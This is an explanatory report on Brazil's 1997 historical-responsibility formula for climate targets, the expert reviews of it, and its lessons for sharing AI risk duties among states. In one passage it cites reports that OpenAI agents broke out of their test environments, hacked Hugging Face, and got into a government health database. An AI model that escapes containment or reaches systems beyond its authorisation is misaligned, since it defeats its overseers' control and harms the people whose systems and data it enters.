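# Historical responsibility in climate negotiations and its lessons for sharing AI risk duties among states

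## Dividing treaty duties among states: the climate case and the AI question

Historical responsibility is the idea that a state's duties should reflect what it has contributed to a problem over time, not only what it does now. Diplomats have argued about it mostly in the United Nations climate negotiations. Brazil raised it there in 1991, and in 1997 proposed a formula that would have shared emission cuts among industrialised countries according to how much each had warmed the planet. Experts spent about a decade testing the calculation. Governments never adopted the formula, but the debate left a detailed record of the choices involved in writing one.

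Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar question. A few states host most of the development of the most capable AI systems, while the risks cross borders. Governments have begun to discuss a common framework for managing those risks, and they will eventually have to decide which duties each state has. No AI treaty assigns duties by a formula like those used for climate, so unattributed comparisons between the two fields are inferences from the climate record, not the position of any state or scholar.

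### The 1992 convention and its principle

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in New York on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit that June, according to the *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* from IIED, a London environmental institute. It came into force in March 1994. A framework convention sets out goals, principles and institutions, and leaves more demanding obligations to later agreements, or protocols. The UNFCCC committed industrialised countries to take measures to limit their emissions, as the European Community (1994) noted when it approved the text, but it set no binding numerical targets for them.

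Those countries are listed in Annex I of the treaty. According to Morrissey (1996), in *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress, the list includes the economically developed countries and the former centrally planned economies that were then moving towards markets. Annex II lists only the first group, which must also give developing countries financial and technological help. Parties on neither list count as developing countries.

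The lists put into practice the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share the problem but do not owe the same effort. The full phrase in the preamble is "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". It gives two reasons for treating states differently: what a state has done and what it is able to do. For the United States in 1992, both reasons supported a heavier duty. Russia had also emitted heavily for decades, but its economy was collapsing. The lists reflect this by placing Russia in Annex I but not in Annex II.

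At a negotiating session in Nairobi in September 1991, Brazil submitted a draft preamble under which parties would contribute "in proportion to their historical responsibilities and their capabilities". The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Preparation of a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991) reproduces the paper, which also asks for attention to sources and sinks of greenhouse gases in proportion to their net contribution to climate change. The preamble that governments adopted the next year keeps historical emissions as a reason for differentiating among states, but it drops the proportional rule and does not quantify the difference. It notes that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries, that emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and that the developing countries' share would grow.

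In 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued an advisory opinion on climate change. The Oxford legal scholar Rajamani argues that the Court resolved a long dispute over whether historical responsibility matters. An analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, finds that the Court nonetheless gave more practical weight to present-day capabilities and left unclear how historical responsibility should operate. These readings are compatible. A state's past counts in law, but there is still no agreed way to say how much.

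### The Berlin Mandate

The members of the convention agreed at their first conference, in Berlin in March and April 1995, to negotiate a protocol in time for their third, in Kyoto in December 1997. Their instructions to the negotiators became known as the Berlin Mandate. According to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future*, industrialised countries would receive quantified targets for limiting and reducing emissions within time frames such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and developing countries would take on no new commitments.

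That left two questions, which Brazil set out at the start of its proposal in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997): how much the Annex I countries should emit as a group, and by what criterion they should share the cuts. Morrissey records two proposals on the first. The small island states wanted Annex I emissions 20% below their 1990 level by 2005, while the European Union proposed cuts of 10% by 2005 and 15 to 20% by 2010. On the second, Brazil's formula was an alternative to a flat rate, under which every country would cut its emissions by the same percentage from a 1990 base year. Some countries favoured the flat rate, arguing that anything else would be very difficult.

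The mandate had critics from the beginning. Morrissey reports a view in Washington that it was flawed because it preserved different commitments for rich and poor countries, and some members of Congress feared a competitive disadvantage for the United States. Others pointed out that developing countries had no route into Annex I as their economies and emissions grew. The second complaint is more useful for AI, because a fixed list of states goes out of date, and the set of countries able to train the most advanced models could change much faster than the set of industrial economies did.

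### Why past emissions matter: stock and flow

Brazil's case for counting history depends on a piece of physics. A flow is what is added in a period, such as a year's emissions; a stock is what has built up, such as the gas now in the air. Warming follows from the stock, in four steps:

1. Burning fuel and clearing forest release carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. This is the flow.
2. Oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon dioxide. The rest stays in the air and raises the concentration, some of it for centuries. Methane lasts only about a decade.
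3. The extra gas traps heat that would otherwise escape to space, and goes on doing so for as long as it remains.
4. The trapped heat raises the temperature at the surface, with a delay, because the oceans take a long time to warm.

In a hypothetical example that ignores natural absorption, one country emits 10 units a year for a century. A second country then starts emitting 10 units a year, while the first continues at the same rate. In their first shared year, a rule based on current emissions would give each country half the duty. But by the end of that year, the first has emitted 1,010 units in total and the second has emitted 10. After a hundred shared years, the totals are 2,000 and 1,000, so the first country still accounts for two-thirds of the accumulated emissions.

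Using a standard scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, Brazil estimated that developing countries' annual emissions would equal those of Annex I (industrialized) countries in 2037. The warming caused by developing countries would not catch up until 2162. The 125-year gap comes from Brazil's own simplified model, so the later date is unreliable as a forecast. It is much more certain that warming would catch up later than emissions, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time. Brazil argued that treating equal annual emissions as equal responsibility therefore overstates developing countries' share.

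One objection to dividing duties by past emissions is that nobody can cut them now, and such a rule may place the heaviest duty on countries that no longer produce most of the gas. Past emissions explain who caused the warming to date, but deciding who should act requires a further argument.

### What an AI treaty would have to divide

Proposals for AI treaties often refer to training compute and open weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, that is, to adjust its internal parameters until it performs well. It is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and it depends on chips and electricity, which an inspector could in principle measure. Open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download and run.

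The duties fall into a few kinds. States might accept limits on development, such as a ceiling on training compute or an agreement to halt certain work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, calls for mechanisms that could suspend hazardous research and stop dangerous deployments. States might also have to test models before release. According to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), Finland and Norway launched an appeal on 21 September 2026 for such testing, independent evaluation and a possible international institution, and the Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support. States might accept inspections as well. The World Internet Conference wants regular reviews of whether countries keep their commitments, and cites nuclear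 verification as a precedent. Finally, states might pay into development funds that would help poorer countries build and govern AI. Payments are easy to divide among states by percentage, whereas the duty to test a model naturally falls to whoever has it.

The climate analogy depends heavily on whether AI risk accumulates, as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere, and that is an open question. Open-weight models are the closest parallel, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies, and any danger they pose persists. A closed model leaves less behind when its developer retires it, although the methods used to build it may spread.

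Some AI harm also differs from warming because it can be traced to an identifiable source. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports the Australian prime minister's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the same air, so climate negotiators needed a method for splitting the total. Where investigators can name the developer of an AI system, ordinary liability may be enough, and a formula for national shares adds little. Such a formula is more relevant to harms that nobody can trace or that many developers together make more likely.

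### Who has invoked the climate principle for AI

No state or scholar appears to have explicitly proposed dividing AI duties among countries according to their historical responsibility for AI risk, though several writers have borrowed other parts of the climate agreements.

The closest proposal comes from a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report says that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens and have hardly any influence on decisions. Citing UN figures, it says that only 7 of the 193 UN member states had taken part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years and that 118 had taken part in none. To remedy this, it recommends "differentiated responsibility-sharing" according to each country's development level, technological capacity and governance foundation.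 Leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier (most advanced) models, and affected parties would keep a right of supervision.

All three criteria describe a country's present condition. A state that pioneered dangerous models would owe less if its capacity later shrank, and a newcomer that caught up with a pioneer would owe just as much. The appendix cites common but differentiated responsibilities as a precedent, alongside the World Trade Organization's special treatment for developing countries, which does not depend on who caused a problem. The recommendation therefore adopts the climate principle's criterion of capability but not its criterion of historical responsibility. The report also cautions that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

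Academic work also mostly favors assigning duties by states' present capacity. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) presents the climate principle as a leading example of matching legal duties to what states can do. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues draw on climate governance among other fields and insist that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and states. They single out these actors for their disproportionate power and leverage, which indicates who could prevent harm now. A historical test would usually pick the same countries, at least while the early leaders remain ahead.

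Other writers on AI borrow different features of the 1992 treaty. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention, the form of the 1992 treaty, may be the most workable option for AI if it combines a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, want a binding treaty with tiered obligations and name climate accords among their models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers whether the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay, obliges states to act on AI or merely justifies action. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a paper that recalls the link between the climate principle and the accumulated stock of greenhouse gas, but that paper is about AI's own emissions rather than the risks of AI systems.

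### What governments said at the UN in 2026

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Jahangir and Hendrix collected eleven positions from outside the Western AI powers and China, and the recurring demands were for a say in the rules and access to the technology. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Barbados said that every state must have the chance to shape rules for a technology that will affect them all. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Bangladesh warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Nigeria and Argentina were wary of restricting AI at all. None of the eleven, as Jahangir and Hendrix summarise them, asked for duties in proportion to past AI development.

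Pakistan's argument has the closest parallel in the climate talks. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he said that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. Developing countries had similarly feared emission limits, and the 1992 preamble answered them by accepting that their share of emissions would grow. An equal freeze on AI development would have the defect that Brazil saw in the flat rate, because it would take each country's position in the base year as given and keep the leading countries ahead.

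President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting dialogue drift toward global governance, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time. But the United States is home to several of the leading developers, and almost any measure of past contribution would give it a large share of the duties, so it has little reason to agree to one.

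On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They looked to governments, businesses and philanthropies to provide it, but proposed no rule for how much each should pay.

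## How Brazil's 1997 proposal turned past emissions into national targets

Brazil submitted its proposal on 28 May 1997, about six months before the Kyoto conference. The document that the UNFCCC circulated two days later contains draft articles for a protocol, an explanation of the reasoning, and eight appendices of equations and tables. Brazil wanted to use a single quantity both to set the total cut and to divide it. It called this quantity "effective emissions", meaning the temperature rise that a country's emissions cause over a period.

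Effective emissions are measured in degrees of warming or in gigatonne-years of carbon (GtCy). One GtCy is roughly a billion tonnes of carbon staying in the air for a year, which by Brazil's conversion warms the planet's surface by 0.0000163°C. The unit reflects when a country emits as well as how much. By 2020, a tonne emitted in 2001 has had 19 years to trap heat, compared with one year for a tonne emitted in 2019, so a country that cut emissions early would get more credit than one that waited.

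### From a collective ceiling to national targets

Under the draft articles, governments would have reached each country's target in six steps:

1. Calculate the warming that Annex I countries would cause between 1990 and 2020 if they held their emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide at the 1990 level. This is the reference.
2. Repeat the calculation with emissions constant until 2000 and then falling steadily to 30% below the 1990 level in 2020. This is the collective ceiling.
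3. Subtract the ceiling from the reference to get the collective target, the amount of warming that the group must avoid.
4. Work out each country's responsibility share, which is its own effective emissions divided by those of all Annex I countries. This step counts the gas that earlier emissions had already left in the air.
5. Multiply the collective target by the country's share to get its national target.
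6. Subtract the national target from the country's own reference to get its national ceiling.

The reference in step 1 starts from zero in 1990 and leaves out gas emitted earlier. Including that gas would not change the collective target, because it would add the same amount to the reference and to the ceiling. Emissions from before 1990 instead affect the formula by changing the shares in step 4.

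Governments would still have had to negotiate the collective ceiling, because the 30% figure does not follow from the physics. The formula would only have divided whatever total they agreed on. An AI treaty built the same way would also need an agreed total before it could assign shares, but states have no common unit for expressing a total reduction in AI risk.

Brazil proposed separate targets for four five-year periods between 2001 and 2020, with new shares for each period. Emissions in one period would therefore affect a country's share in the next. Each government could choose its mix of gases and its timing within a period, because the ceiling applied to the resulting warming, not to any one year's emissions.

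Brazil described the results as "the starting point for negotiations", in which governments would allow for the special circumstances that the 1992 convention recognises. It also considered dividing the burden according to the cost of the cuts, as economists often do, but thought governments were unlikely ever to agree on how to measure that cost.

### The "policy maker model"

The large climate models of the 1990s needed supercomputers, and few delegations could have checked their results. Brazil offered a much simpler "policy maker model" that fits in two equations. The first converts emissions into concentration:

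ρ(t) = C ∫ ε(t′) e^(−(t − t′)/τ) dt′

Here ε(t′) is the amount of a gas emitted in year t′, ρ(t) is the extra concentration in year t, and τ is the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere. The extra concentration in any year is the sum of all past emissions, with older ones reduced more by exponential decay. Brazil used a lifetime of 140 years for carbon dioxide and about 12 for methane. With these values, 80% of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 would still be in the air in 2020, but only 8% of the methane.

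The second equation converts concentration into warming:

ΔT(t) = β ∫ ρ(t′) dt′

The temperature rise is the running sum of yearly concentrations. Brazil chose the constants C and β so that the results for 1990 to 2020 would match those of MAGICC, a simple climate model that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used.

Scientists at the time estimated that doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming. Brazil pointed out that this uncertainty hardly matters for dividing responsibility. If the true warming is two times larger than estimated, every country's contribution doubles and the shares stay the same.

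Two weaknesses are more serious. The second equation omits the heat that escapes back to space, so warming in the model never fades. Brazil also judged the model accurate enough for periods of about 30 years, but its illustrations run from the mid-nineteenth century to 2200.

The equations also need two start dates, one for adding up emissions and one for adding up the resulting warming. The UNFCCC document describes both as arbitrary. Brazil suggested counting emissions from as far back as possible but warming only from 1990. The start date for warming greatly affects how much older emissions count. For example, if the warming sum starts in 1990 and is assessed in 2010, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1910 counts for 10.5 tonne-years and a tonne emitted in 2000 counts for 9.7. If the sum starts when each tonne is emitted, the older one counts for about 71.

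Brazil seems to have used the longer sum in its worked figures. It attributed about 6,730 GtCy to Annex I emissions from before 1990. To reach that total in 20 years, those countries alone would have had to raise the concentration of carbon dioxide by about 156 parts per million, roughly twice the total rise since pre-industrial times. If this reading is correct, the national shares in the proposal give the oldest emissions far more weight than Brazil's own suggestion would have.

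### The worked illustration

To illustrate the formula, Brazil calculated a target for each Annex I country. It used the small island states' better-known proposal of a 20% cut rather than its own ceiling of 30% by 2020. It applied the 20% cut to 2010, with emissions flat until 2000 and falling steadily afterwards. It counted only carbon dioxide from energy use and cement, because those were the only data available for every country.

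On these assumptions, the whole group's reference is 418.1 GtCy and its ceiling is 409.1 GtCy, so the collective target is the difference, 9.0 GtCy. The United Kingdom's share is 14.13%, so its national target is 1.27 GtCy. Because its own reference is only 17.9 GtCy, it would have to avoid 7.1% of the warming from its new emissions, compared with 2.2% for the group. This is 3.3 times the group's effort and would mean cutting UK emissions in 2010 by 66% instead of 20%.

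There is a quicker way to get the same answer. Brazil did not state it, but it follows from the proposal's tables, and it works because every country's emissions follow a path of the same shape:

national cut = collective cut × (share with pre-1990 emissions ÷ share without them)

For the United Kingdom, this gives 14.13 ÷ 4.28 × 20 = 66%. For the United States it is 42.26 ÷ 36.86 × 20 = 22.9%, and for Japan 3.56 ÷ 8.09 × 20 = 8.8%. All three match the national cuts in the proposal. The table below adds three more countries, and its last column applies the shortcut to a collective cut of 30%.

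| Country | Share without pre-1990 emissions | Share with them | National cut if the group cuts 20% | National cut if the group cuts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.28% | 14.13% | 66.0% | 99.0% |
| Belgium | 0.79% | 1.52% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| Germany | 7.35% | 10.24% | 27.9% | 41.8% |
| United States | 36.86% | 42.26% | 22.9% | 34.4% |
| Russia | 18.02% | 9.89% | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Japan | 8.09% | 3.56% | 8.8% | 13.2% |

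The shortcut shows that a country's percentage cut depends on how its share of accumulated warming compares with its share of new emissions, not on its total emissions. The United States has by far the largest share of both, but the two shares are close, so its cut is only slightly above average. The United Kingdom industrialised early and then grew slowly, so its share of the warming is much larger than its share of new emissions.

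This produces some odd targets. According to the proposal's own figures, Australia emitted about 4.0 tonnes of carbon per person in 1990 and the United Kingdom about 2.6. But Australia's cut would have been 10.8%, less than a sixth of the United Kingdom's, because most of Australia's emissions were recent.

Leaving out pre-1990 emissions makes the two shares identical, so every country cuts by exactly 20%. Brazil noted that this is the same as the flat rate. Choosing the flat rate therefore means deciding that responsibility begins in 1990. Brazil also objected on practical grounds that countries that had kept their emissions low until 1990 would have to cut by the same percentage as the rest, although each further cut costs more as an energy system becomes cleaner.

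Of the 35 Annex I countries in the illustration, 26 would have had smaller cuts under Brazil's formula than under the flat rate of 20%. But the nine with larger cuts include the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and France, and a protocol without them would have achieved little.

### Where the formula breaks

The formula can assign a country a cut of more than 100%, which the country could meet only by removing more gas from the air than it emits. On the illustration's figures, the United Kingdom's cut reaches 100% when the collective cut is 30.3% (4.28 divided by 14.13). Brazil's proposed ceiling was 30%. The comparison is inexact, because that ceiling applied to 2020 and Brazil would have recalculated the shares along the way, but the illustration implies that the United Kingdom would have had to end almost all its fossil fuel emissions within about two decades.

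Other countries reach the limit at larger collective cuts: Belgium at 52%, Germany at 72% and the United States at 87%. Brazil's table for the United States continues past this point without comment, listing an American cut of 103% when the group cuts 90%. If the group eliminated its emissions, the shortcut would assign cuts of 330% to the United Kingdom and 44% to Japan. The United Kingdom would have to remove more than twice its 1990 emissions from the air, while Japan would still emit more than half as much as it did in 1990.

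This happens because the formula bases a country's share of the duty on its contribution to the stock of gas, but the country can carry out that duty only by reducing its flow of new emissions. The further a country's emissions have declined relative to other countries', the less it has left to cut. The equivalent for AI would be a state that trained many of the early powerful models and then fell behind. A similar formula could require it to give up more AI development than it was still doing.

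Brazil's proposal included some ways to deal with targets above 100%. Governments could adjust the shares in negotiation, and a country that could not meet its target at home could buy the difference from another that had cut more than its own target required. With trading, a country could meet a target of 103% by paying other countries for part of the cut. But the formula would then in effect be dividing up costs, which Brazil had declined to do directly because it doubted that governments could agree on how to measure them. The proposal does not include the simpler fix of capping cuts at 100% and passing the excess on to the other countries.

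### Estimating emissions before 1950

The British figure also depends on estimates of emissions before 1950. Brazil took its national data from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, whose published table covered 1950 to 1990. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for much longer than 40 years, so Brazil needed figures for earlier decades too. It found the growth rate that best fitted each country's emissions between 1950 and 1973, when global emissions rose smoothly, and assumed that the country's emissions had grown at that rate every year since 1840.

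The method is very sensitive to post-war growth. If two countries had equal emissions in 1950, but one country's emissions then grew at 1% a year and the other's at 5%, projecting those rates backwards would put the slow-growing country's 1900 emissions at 61% of its 1950 level and the fast-growing country's at less than 9%. For 1840 to 1949, the method would attribute more than three times as much pollution to the slow-growing country, although it uses no data from before 1950 for either country.

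The United Kingdom resembles the slow-growing country, so the method assigns it large emissions going far back in time. Much of this is accurate, since Britain burned coal on an industrial scale before anyone else. The error is more likely to be in the figures for its competitors. In 1950 Germany and Japan were still recovering from the war, and their rapid growth over the next two decades was partly a return to earlier levels. Projecting this growth backwards makes their pre-war industries look smaller than they were, which lowers their shares and raises Britain's.

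The method therefore probably inflated the UK share. The size of the error is uncertain because the proposal has no measured emissions from before 1950 to compare with its curves, and a smooth curve could miss periods when British coal use was unusually high. Brazil presented the numbers as illustrations and did not vouch for the data. But even a small correction would matter, because if the United Kingdom's share were 10% instead of 14%, its emissions cut would fall from 66% to about 47%.

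Brazil also had to estimate past emissions for states formed when a country broke up. It usually divided the former country's emissions among them in proportion to what each emitted in 1990. The proposal therefore gave Russia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania the same cut, 10.98%, regardless of their industrial histories. Any formula that counted past AI training compute would need similar estimates wherever developers had published no figures, and the states that kept the best records might end up with the largest measured shares.

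*The Brazilian Proposal and other Options for International Burden Sharing* (den Elzen, Berk and colleagues, 1999) evaluated Brazil's method for the Netherlands. It found that the method also overstated the contribution of industrialised countries as a group to CO2 increases, according to edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to CO2 increases*.

### The fine and the clean development fund

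Brazil wanted countries that missed their targets to pay. At the end of each five-year period, a country whose effective emissions exceeded its ceiling would owe 3.33 US dollars for every tonne-year (tCy) of excess. For a period of n years, the rate was 20 ÷ (n + 1) dollars per tCy, which Brazil equated with 10 dollars per tonne of carbon.

The equivalence is easy to reconstruct if we ignore natural decay. Suppose a country emits one tonne too much in each of five years. By the end, the first tonne has counted for five years, the second for four, and so on down to one year for the last. That makes 15 tonne-years for five tonnes, or three per tonne, so at 3.33 dollars per tonne-year, each tonne costs 10 dollars.

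That was a low price, equal to about 2.70 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. Brazil chose it because some estimates suggested it would be enough to pay for "no-regret" measures in developing countries, those worth taking even without climate change. But it would also have weakened the targets, because a government whose cuts at home cost more would have had a financial reason to miss its target and pay. At that price, the United Kingdom could have ignored its 66% cut for a few billion dollars over two decades.

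In the UNFCCC document, Brazil tested the fine on the United States, using reported emissions for 1990 to 1994 and assuming they then returned to the 1990 level. The excess by 2010 came to 8.4 GtCy. Brazil did not calculate the fine in dollars, but it would be about $8 billion if the whole 20 years counted as one period, and $28 billion at the five-year rate.

The test also has a data problem. If the United States had held its emissions exactly at the 1990 level, its excess should have equalled its national target of 3.8 GtCy, but the excess in the test is more than twice that. Higher emissions in 1993 and 1994 account for a small part of the difference. Most of it arises because Brazil calculated the ceiling from the Oak Ridge data but took the emissions from the US government's inventory, which put the 1990 level 2 to 3% higher. This small discrepancy nearly doubled the fine. Any treaty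 with financial penalties, including one on AI, would have to specify one data set for both the limit and the test of compliance.

The money would have gone into a clean development fund for countries outside Annex I. Their governments could apply for money for climate projects, up to a limit proportional to their country's contribution to warming, so the largest emitters among developing countries could claim the most. In Brazil's simulation, the limit was 32% of the fund for China, 9% for India, 3% for Brazil, 0.19% for Bangladesh and less than 0.001% for the Maldives.

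Brazil defended this rule by arguing that money for cutting emissions should go where there are the most emissions to cut. That is reasonable for a fund meant mainly to cut emissions, and the draft articles reserved no more than 10% of the money for adaptation to climate change. But under this rule, a larger contribution to warming would have given an industrialised (Annex I) country a heavier duty and a developing country a bigger claim on the money. Countries that had done little to cause warming but stood to suffer badly from it would have received almost nothing.

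The fund's income was also uncertain. Industrialised (Annex I) countries could trade with one another, so a country that exceeded its emissions ceiling could buy unused allowances from one that stayed below its own. As Brazil acknowledged, the fund would receive payments only if the group as a whole exceeded its ceiling, so developing countries would have gained financially only in that case.

### What happened at Kyoto

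The formula was outside the main negotiations from the first day of the conference. According to the UNFCCC report of the session, the chairman of the pre-Kyoto talks, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina, told delegates on 1 December 1997 that his group had been unable to fully address parts of Brazil's proposal. The conference set up a committee to negotiate the protocol but placed the proposal under a separate agenda item for other matters of implementation. On 5 December, six days before adopting the Kyoto Protocol, it referred the proposal to the convention's scientific advisory body (SBSTA) for advice on the method and the science. The advice was due at the next annual conference, after the first national targets had been set.

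Governments settled those targets by political bargaining. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Brazil's illustration had produced cuts of 66% for the United Kingdom alone, 22.9% for the United States and 8.8% for Japan. José Miguez of Brazil's science ministry complained afterwards that negotiators had not tried to establish an objective criterion for how much to cut and for how long. He also argued, in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, that the protocol's average cut of 5% around 2010 would allow more warming than the industrialised countries' earlier commitment to return to 1990 levels by 2000 and stay there. Comparing annual emissions in 2010 would miss this, because it ignores the gas that builds up in the meantime.

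The fund survived in a very different form. UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil* describes it as "overtaken" by the Clean Development Mechanism in Article 12 of the protocol. Under Brazil's plan, an industrialised country would have paid a penalty into the fund for exceeding its limit. Under the mechanism, it could pay for a project that reduced emissions in a developing country and count the reduction towards its own target.

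In *A Brazilian Proposal*, published in the Indian magazine *Down To Earth* in 1998, Qaiyum argued that industrialised countries had perverted the original idea to avoid cutting emissions at home. By this account, negotiators from the United States, Japan, Brazil, China and other countries drafted the new version together. South Africa objected that it set no limit on how much of a target a country could meet abroad, and India opposed it. The United States pressed for it with support from Latin American and small island states.

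Qaiyum was right that the change reversed the purpose of the payments. But the new arrangement had one advantage for developing countries, because money could reach them even if every industrialised country met its target. Brazil's idea of trading among industrialised countries also had a counterpart in the final agreement. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, noted in its summary of Kyoto that the protocol established emissions trading.

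Qaiyum reports that Brazil asked governments to take up the formula again at a meeting in Bonn in June 1998, and that China supported it. The European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Australia raised concerns about reconstructing historical emissions and the availability of data, and even Greenpeace thought the method needed improvement. Brazil offered to hold a workshop to develop it.

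## What the expert reviews found

At Kyoto, governments asked the convention's scientific advisory body for advice on Brazil's method. The first reviews found that the 1997 equations needed correcting. Research groups in China, Canada, France, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands found similar faults, according to den Elzen and Schaeffer (2000), in *Assessment of major uncertainties in calculating regional contributions to climate change*, a report from the Dutch environment institute RIVM. Researchers took most of another decade to establish how reliable a corrected calculation could be.

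### The Dutch study and the missing heat loss

In July 1999, den Elzen and colleagues published an assessment that used a computer tool called FAIR (Framework to Assess International Regimes for burden sharing). FAIR links a simple climate model to various rules for dividing emission cuts, so a user can change either the science or the rule and see how each region's target changes. Den Elzen and colleagues judged Brazil's original method "scientifically incorrect". The environmental news site edie reported that the method overstated the industrialised countries' contribution to both carbon dioxide and warming, because both of its equations were faulty.

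The first equation gave all carbon dioxide a single lifetime of 140 years. In *Scientific and methodological aspects of the Brazilian Proposal*, a presentation to a UNFCCC workshop, den Elzen and Metz (2001) compared its results with those of two other models. For a standard scenario of growing emissions, Brazil's equation put the concentration in 2100 too high, at 800 parts per million, compared with 690 and 710 in the other models. For a scenario designed to level off at 450, its result was too low, at 380 compared with 445 and 450. No single lifetime can reproduce what happens to carbon dioxide, because oceans and plants take up part of each year's emissions quickly and the rest stays in the air for much longer.

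The omission of heat loss from the second equation distorted the shares more. The UNFCCC report on a 2001 expert meeting says that estimating warming this way is valid only for very short periods. A warmer surface sends more heat out to space, so if the concentration of gas stays constant, the temperature rises for a while and then levels off, whereas in Brazil's equation it would rise for ever.

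Under the 1997 equations, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted 100 years ago accounts for 7.4 times as much of today's warming as one emitted 10 years ago. If the surface can lose heat and its temperature adjusts over a typical time of 20 years, the ratio falls to 1.5. With a typical time of 10 years, it falls to 0.9, so the older tonne accounts for slightly less warming than the newer one.

Those adjustment times are only illustrations, but the Dutch study supported a fast response. It criticised Brazil for suggesting a long delay between a rise in carbon dioxide and the resulting warming, when most other models showed the temperature responding within a few years. The error counted most against countries that industrialised early. The 66% cut for the United Kingdom in Brazil's illustration therefore probably resulted in part from this error, as well as from the doubtful emission estimates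 for the years before 1950.

### Brazil's revised method

Brazil accepted the criticism and brought a corrected calculation to the climate conference in Buenos Aires in November 1998. It hosted an expert meeting at Cachoeira Paulista in May 1999 and presented a further revision that autumn. *Nota sobre la relacion de dependencia temporal entre las emisiones de gases* (Meira Filho and Gonzalez Miguez, 2000) describes the new method. Meira Filho was then head of Brazil's space agency, and Miguez was the science ministry official who had complained about the Kyoto targets.

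They replaced the single lifetime for carbon dioxide with five, each applying to a fraction of the gas. They also let the temperature adjust. Their equation uses several adjustment times, but with only one it reduces to this:

ΔT(t) = k ∫ ρ(t′) e^(−(t − t′)/τc) dt′

The symbols ρ and ΔT have the same meaning as before, τc is the adjustment time and k is a constant. The new exponential term makes the heating from each past year fade as the surface loses heat. If τc is infinitely long, the term equals 1 and the equation reduces to the 1997 one. Meira Filho and Gonzalez Miguez call the 1997 model a special case of the new one, which is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the planet never cools.

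Den Elzen and colleagues considered the revision a major improvement and thought techniques from existing models could fix its remaining faults. The revision still overstated the industrialised countries' share of the warming, partly because, as edie reported, it counted the carbon absorbed by the oceans but not by land. Den Elzen and Metz also showed that its temperature still responded much more slowly than in most larger climate models. This slow response gave too small a share to countries whose emissions grew late, because their recent emissions had not yet caused much warming in the model.

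The experts at Cachoeira Paulista concluded that the scientific and technical basis for implementing the proposal was sufficient. Den Elzen and Schaeffer's results offer some support for this conclusion within the industrialised group. They found that shares among the Annex I regions were "remarkably insensitive" to the uncertainties they tested, although shares for the whole world varied considerably. But they tested large regions, with the OECD countries of Europe treated as one, and a method that is reliable for Western Europe as a whole can still be badly wrong about Britain.

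### The 2002 model comparison

The UNFCCC secretariat took over the review at the request of the scientific advisory body. Few governments showed much interest. When the secretariat asked them to nominate experts, it received only a few additional names, and nobody answered its invitation to send information on the proposal. Fourteen scientists met in Bonn in May 2001, chaired by Bert Metz, who had co-written the Dutch study. They were more cautious than those at the Cachoeira Paulista meeting. They thought emission data from 1990 onwards were good enough for the purpose, but found much larger uncertainties in earlier data and said the figures for land-use change and forestry needed major improvement. They recommended running several existing climate models on the same input data, with the computer code open to inspection.

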